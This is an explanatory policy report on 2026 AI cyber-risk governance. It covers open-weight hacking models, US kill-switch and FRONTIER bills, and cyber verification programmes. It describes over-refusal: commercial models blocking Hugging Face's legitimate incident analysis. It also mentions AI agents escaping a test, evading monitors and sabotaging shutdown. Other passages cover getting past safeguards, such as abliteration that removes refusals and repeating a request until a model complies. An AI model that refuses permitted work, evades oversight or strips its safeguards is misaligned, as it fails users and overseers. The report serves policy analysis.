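People who test a product without its maker's permission risk being sued or losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbor" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established good practice. (The safe harbor that Knake proposed would protect software companies instead.) Such a law could cover someone who finds a data leak, tests a hiring model for bias or tries to get past a model's safeguards against weapons requests. It would not give researchers access to a model that its developer keeps private.

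### Open-weight models

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer cannot later change the model or take it away. A criminal gets the same advantages, and the model's safeguards may hardly slow him down. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

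The best open models that AISI tested performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison used simulated networks without active defenders, and it does not cover other dangers such as biological weapons. The American testing center, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable at hacking as a closed model from February.

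Open-weight models became the subject of a political fight in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an open letter of 24 July that urged the US government not to ban them. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, followed later by OpenAI and Google. Three days after the letter, Nvidia and dozens of other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Nvidia argued that defenders lose time in an attack if they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines.

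Anthropic joined neither effort. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to judge whether open models were riskier.

That left the two sides closer than the publicity made them seem, but they still had to agree on what should happen when a model fails the test. The answer matters more for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it after release. Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models and has since moved to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic sells access to closed models.

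Z.ai tried a compromise in August with GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. This was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower than both on a harder test of exploiting flaws. Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to warn software publishers, but many organisations take longer to install a fix.

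By November the dispute had shifted to modified copies of models. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. People now remove that part, a process called **abliteration**, to make models much less likely to refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated or otherwise stripped of safeguards. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", but others marketed for attacks remained.

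The number of uploads is a poor measure of danger, since it doesn't show how capable the models are or what people do with them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, says it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Ding and Anderson report more direct evidence of misuse in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. According to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

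Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix the vulnerabilities in an open model because everyone can see them. This is a good argument about flaws that endanger the model's users, but such fixes do not stop someone who has deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

Legislators might achieve more by regulating the sites that distribute modified models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but thinks making the modified models freely available adds to the risk. Removing them from popular sites would make casual misuse harder without requiring the recall of existing copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can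 work only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published conditions in December for opening the weights of future models. Reducing a model's skill is probably harder to undo than teaching it to refuse, because less of the skill remains for a user to recover. But defenders may need that skill to understand an attack.

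Digital-rights arguments also fall on both sides of the question of restricting open models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater threat than the models themselves, partly because officials who can choose between kinds of model may interfere with access to information. But Stokel-Walker's publication, Transformer, reported in June that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American political figures. The people targeted have a digital-rights complaint too, and a later takedown cannot remove copies on private computers.

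### Safeguards that refuse security work

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first account of the July attack, explains why the company turned to an open model. To have AI analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned inside the company. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A later report, quoted by Fortune, named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

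David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face took a more moderate view, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines.

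In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, made the narrower complaint that no frontier provider offered investigators a verified way round the safeguards. But Anthropic had introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April, and OpenAI had one called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, says that some applicants reported approval within a business day and urges companies to enrol before an incident.

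These programmes address only part of the complaint. Anthropic says that in July its programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable. Even a one-day wait for access would have been longer than Hugging Face's whole analysis. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. The training organisation SANS says that "almost everyone" in cyber defence is outside such programmes.

The security firm LRQA replies that there is no evidence that ordinary forensic methods would have failed. This is consistent with Hugging Face's own account that the AI saved time. But an attacker moving between servers can do more damage while investigators spend days reading logs.

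A filter that judges only the text of a request cannot distinguish defenders from attackers who submit the same text. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers submit the same malicious code. The filter must either allow or refuse all 1,000 requests. If 20% of the defenders have enrolled in a verification programme, the company can safely help those 198, but it would still refuse the other 792. Attackers can also exploit the filter. WWT says some now add content to their malware to make AI models refuse to analyse it.

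Strict settings also affect routine work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked when he asked Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options in Git, a common program for managing code. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the researcher Suiche defends launching with strict settings, as long as companies relax them later.

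The US government gave companies a reason not to relax their cyber safeguards. In June it used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the decision, in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". If companies face severe penalties for letting one attacker through but none for turning away thousands of defenders, they will refuse too many legitimate requests.

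### Restricted access and monitored users

Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing instead. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

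The benefit is that selected defenders have time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use similar tools without supervision, roughly four to seven months if open models stay that far behind. When a selected company finds a flaw in Linux and Linux's developers publish a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a hospital that runs its own outdated booking system gains nothing unless somebody with access examines that system. Saxe, the former Meta security specialist, complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models gave attackers nearly the same abilities just as defenders were denied Mythos.

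Anthropic has since widened access. Under the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals and organisations can apply for a defensive tier that includes newer Mythos models. Only organisations can apply for a second tier, for authorised attacks on computer systems, which allows up to 75 approved users. A third tier, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

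Individual applicants must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data, although some organisations are exempt. The company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Helton compares the programme to laws that make banks identify their customers, and points out that nobody can do this research from an anonymous account. Someone investigating spyware used by a government may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

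Monitoring catches misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports that over six months it identified and disrupted cyber operations by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated users. Those are only the operations it noticed, and an attacker who loses an account can switch to an open-weight model. The company's stored records may also contain passwords and personal details from attacks that its honest customers are investigating. These records would be valuable to a thief, and a government could demand them.

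Companies could reduce some of these burdens without giving up the controls. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the required records in cloud storage they control. Published admission rules, a right of appeal and a deadline for deleting records would help individuals and small organisations that cannot negotiate special terms. Emergency admission would help a company that is attacked before it has enrolled.

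### Disputes that remain

People can support better isolation, protection of model weights, incident reports, audits or legal protection for researchers without agreeing on whether AI might cause extinction, though they may still argue over cost and the details of each rule. Much of the dispute over refusals is also practical. Companies could measure how many legitimate requests they block, how quickly they approve defenders and how much misuse follows when they loosen a safeguard.

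Open weights are harder to settle because publishing them lets anyone use the model without permission and makes it impossible to recall. The right choice may also depend on the danger. Defenders can use an open hacking model to repair the flaws it finds, but an open model that helped design a pathogen would not speed up vaccine production, so someone could accept publishing the first and oppose publishing the second. EFF's objection to release limits would still apply to both, because an official would have to decide which models were too dangerous. With restricted access, a company decides which customers can use its model, and a defender it rejects has to apply again or find another model.

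## Who should hold authority over frontier AI in the United States

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would each let a different department decide when to stop a company from running a dangerous model. One would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law and includes the cybersecurity agency CISA. The other would give it to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business and includes CAISI, the center that tests advanced models. In September, a senator proposed leaving the decision to the companies.

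The choice of who holds authority over frontier AI depends partly on whether people see a model that doesn't follow its instructions as a security threat, an industrial hazard or an engineering fault. That choice affects what officials can keep secret and whose interests they have to consider.

### The three bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would apply to an AI system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company offering it at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so after an incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic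 harm. However, the Secretary could also give the order after a lesser incident, such as a model hiding a single action from its monitoring software.

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would leave its use to the company rather than the government, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

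The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on prevention. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessor to judge whether the plan was good enough. The Commerce Department would license these assessors, who would report at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

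| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from monitors, pursuing unintended goals, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | A system that people can no longer control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or evading control |
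| Trigger | An incident has occurred | The company's own judgement | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Powers | Homeland Security can order anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown | The company operates the switch | Commerce can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying an order | $20 million a day | No government order to disobey | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations |
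| Oversight | Appeal to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court; report to Congress | No government decision to review | Hearing, then a federal court; reports to Congress |
| Rights | No provision | Kennedy's stated aim was to balance innovation and public safety | No duties on developers, but states can still apply civil-rights and privacy laws to AI users |

The Kill Switch Act, as drafted, may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu cited unauthorised hacking by advanced models as a reason to pass the bill, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it sets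 no such condition for other structured testing. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and the main model was for internal research. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover such a case.

The FRONTIER Act would cover internal models. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had lost control of a model, though the bill does not define loss of control. Suspending the model would have been harder to justify. The attack did limited damage, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that continued use threatened a disaster on the scale in the table.

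### Secrecy and the interests each bill protects

Under the Kill Switch Act, the non-public information that companies give the government is exempt from federal, state and local open-records laws. Homeland Security would have to report each order to Congress, and the company would have to tell affected users where practicable, but neither would have to publish the order. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessors' reports from the federal open-records law but requires companies to publish redacted versions. Officials can ask for a review of redactions that go too far.

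Commerce would have to publish its final orders, but not the provisional ones that come first. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts normally could not review it until a final order followed. Someone whose work depended on the model might therefore wait more than six weeks for an official explanation.

Neither bill gives users much protection. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after an incident, and the order would have to be proportionate, but only the company could appeal it. An immigration lawyer would have no remedy under the bill if the department she was suing ordered her account suspended.

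The two departments would also weigh different factors. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would consider national security, costs to small businesses and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The assessors under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose an assessor multiplied the probability of a disaster by its cost and passed any model whose benefits exceeded the result. A model with benefits of $30 billion a year would pass if it carried a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. It would fail if the chance were 5%, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. Yet a model with benefits of $600 billion a year could pass despite a 5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $500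 billion. This comparison would not count discrimination and lost privacy as costs, although it could count convenience and higher productivity as benefits. Müller and Spielkamp's objection to expected-value reasoning would apply to a federal safety standard based on this calculation.

### The argument about "cybersecurity"

In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) welcome Congress's interest in these bills but warn that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They contrast who would hold power under the three proposals and quote the argument for the FRONTIER Act that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

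The Kill Switch Act is in the part of federal law that governs CISA and requires the Secretary to act through the agency's director, but much of what it covers has little to do with hacking. If a diagnostic model unexpectedly gave advice that killed ten patients, CISA's director would handle the case. He would have to consider how many other patients the model was saving, which is a medical and political question that experience of defending networks would not help him much to answer.

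Officials' own account of AI similarly offers little help in deciding whether a company should release a particular model, though it makes sense as a guide to defending computers. In *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, Starks (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a September conference that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" in finding flaws and writing code. He said it had exposed weaknesses that people had neglected for decades. Officials from the FBI and CISA also stressed basic precautions. This position is close to EFF's.

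Even if authority moved to Commerce, a company's protections would still depend on how officials described the risk. The FRONTIER Act would prevent any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure, which provides for a written finding, a hearing and an expiry date. Under the bill, Anthropic could go to court over export controls like those that blocked its models in June if the government's main reason for them was an imminent catastrophe. But officials who said they were protecting national cybersecurity could argue that the procedure did not apply.

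Supporters of the security agencies can reply that they have expertise, access to secrets and experience of acting quickly. If foreign spies were preparing to steal a model, an intelligence agency might know before Commerce or the developer did. In its June proposal for a federal law, discussed below, OpenAI listed classified intelligence, expertise in cyber and weapons defence, and secure computing among the government's unique assets.

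The intelligence agencies' expertise and access to secrets are strong reasons to consult them, but weaker reasons to put them in charge. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The only person the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult is an official in the same department. Requiring the Secretary to consult the intelligence agencies too would fix this weakness without giving them control.

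The argument from speed is weaker. Commerce could also act without notice in an emergency, and its order would take effect as soon as the company received it. CISA has been slow on a related task. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. CISA, which is responsible for that law, has since lost staff, and the Kill Switch Act would give it 90 days to write its first rules.

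Giving the Commerce Department authority also has drawbacks. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in a single definition and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it. The new official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, but the bill provides no general budget for the work. Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the companies it would regulate.

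### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, before any of the three bills. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the common elements of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent states from regulating the same risks. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, whereas that month's executive order made testing voluntary.

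Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The value of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. If companies released six models in 90 days, roughly the rate that critics of the executive order cited, and each evaluation took 30 days, a single team would finish three, and the other three models could be released unevaluated.

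Khan also doubts that anyone can yet carry out some of the evaluations. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would test. OpenAI's plan also relied on private assessors, a profession that hardly exists. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so Khan thinks government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent.

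The FRONTIER Act also relies on private assessors, whom the developers would hire themselves. Assessors would have to show their independence from the industry, and Commerce could revoke their licences. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they had failed to prevent. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. The threat of losing a licence might matter to an assessor with many clients, but revoking it would not compensate victims.

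Anthropic's proposal came eight days after OpenAI's. It based testing on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That power answers Khan's objection to an evaluator without any. It also comes close to the licensing that EFF opposes, because an official could keep a lawful product off the market. The companies disagree at least as sharply as the departments do, since their dispute is over whether anyone in government should be able to block a release before harm occurs.

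Khan considers OpenAI's narrow definition of "safety" the most important choice in its document. The definition covers cyberattacks, weapons, recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but not privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs or harm to consumers. She finds this defensible, because the risks it covers have the worst possible outcomes, but convenient for developers, because the harms it omits lead to most of the regulation that imposes continuing costs on them. The FRONTIER Act is similarly narrow. It would leave a case such as a hospital's use of a biased chatbot to other laws.

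### Preemption of state laws

Whether other laws would remain in force depends on **preemption**, the power of federal law to override state law. Congress had already rejected a broad version in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, published in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, included a three-year freeze.

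Both main camps in the priorities dispute had reasons to dislike that draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement calling it a "giveaway to the AI industry". A letter signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state protections in court.

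The July version, the FRONTIER Act, replaced the freeze with a narrower ban that had no end date. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, though California could argue that the word "new" exempts SB 53 because it is an existing law.

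If the companies won that argument, the public could temporarily have less protection than before. Khan identified this danger in OpenAI's blueprint, under which states would lose their powers before the federal system was ready. The July bill would create the same gap. Its ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their risk plans and hire auditors. The largest would not need a licensed assessor until a year after Commerce had licensed the first one able to do the work. Officials could issue emergency orders immediately, but they would have fewer reports to base them on.

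The bill expressly allows states to protect children and to apply civil-rights, privacy and consumer laws to organisations that use AI. It is less clear whether a state could require developers themselves to test for bias. The ban covers only catastrophic risks, so it should not block such a requirement. But the bill exempts civil-rights laws only if they put no duties on developers concerning training, testing or release, and a company could use that wording to challenge a bias-testing law.

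State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend their lawsuits. This could spare a company from facing two cases about the same conduct, but it would also let an administration friendly to the company take over the case and pursue it weakly.

Trahan changed her position on 19 November, after the elections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new summary makes the federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not published the full text. A floor would reduce the risk of a gap, but a company operating in every state might still face several sets of rules.

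That is the industry's main objection. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a forecast that rests on the group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a more practical example that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave at a December panel. Some state online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. The problem is real, but it comes from child-safety and privacy rules that the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave in place.

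Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, suggested at the same panel that Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division makes sense in principle because a model that escapes in Utah can attack computers anywhere. But states have been acting on catastrophic risk because Congress has not. Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. That would give companies more consistent rules, and residents of those states would lose little protection.

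### Where the bills stand after the elections

None of the three bills had become law by early December. Kennedy had tried to pass his on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Anews reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Lieu had wanted his bill passed by the end of the year, but it was also still pending. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

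A separate Senate effort had seemed more promising. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people involved saw a bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, as the only one with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

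The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 or more of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. President Trump, whom Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described as opposed to regulation, can still veto legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

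Democrats also have to decide which of their committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The decision could influence which department gets authority over frontier AI, because members of a homeland security committee have an interest in giving it to the department they oversee.
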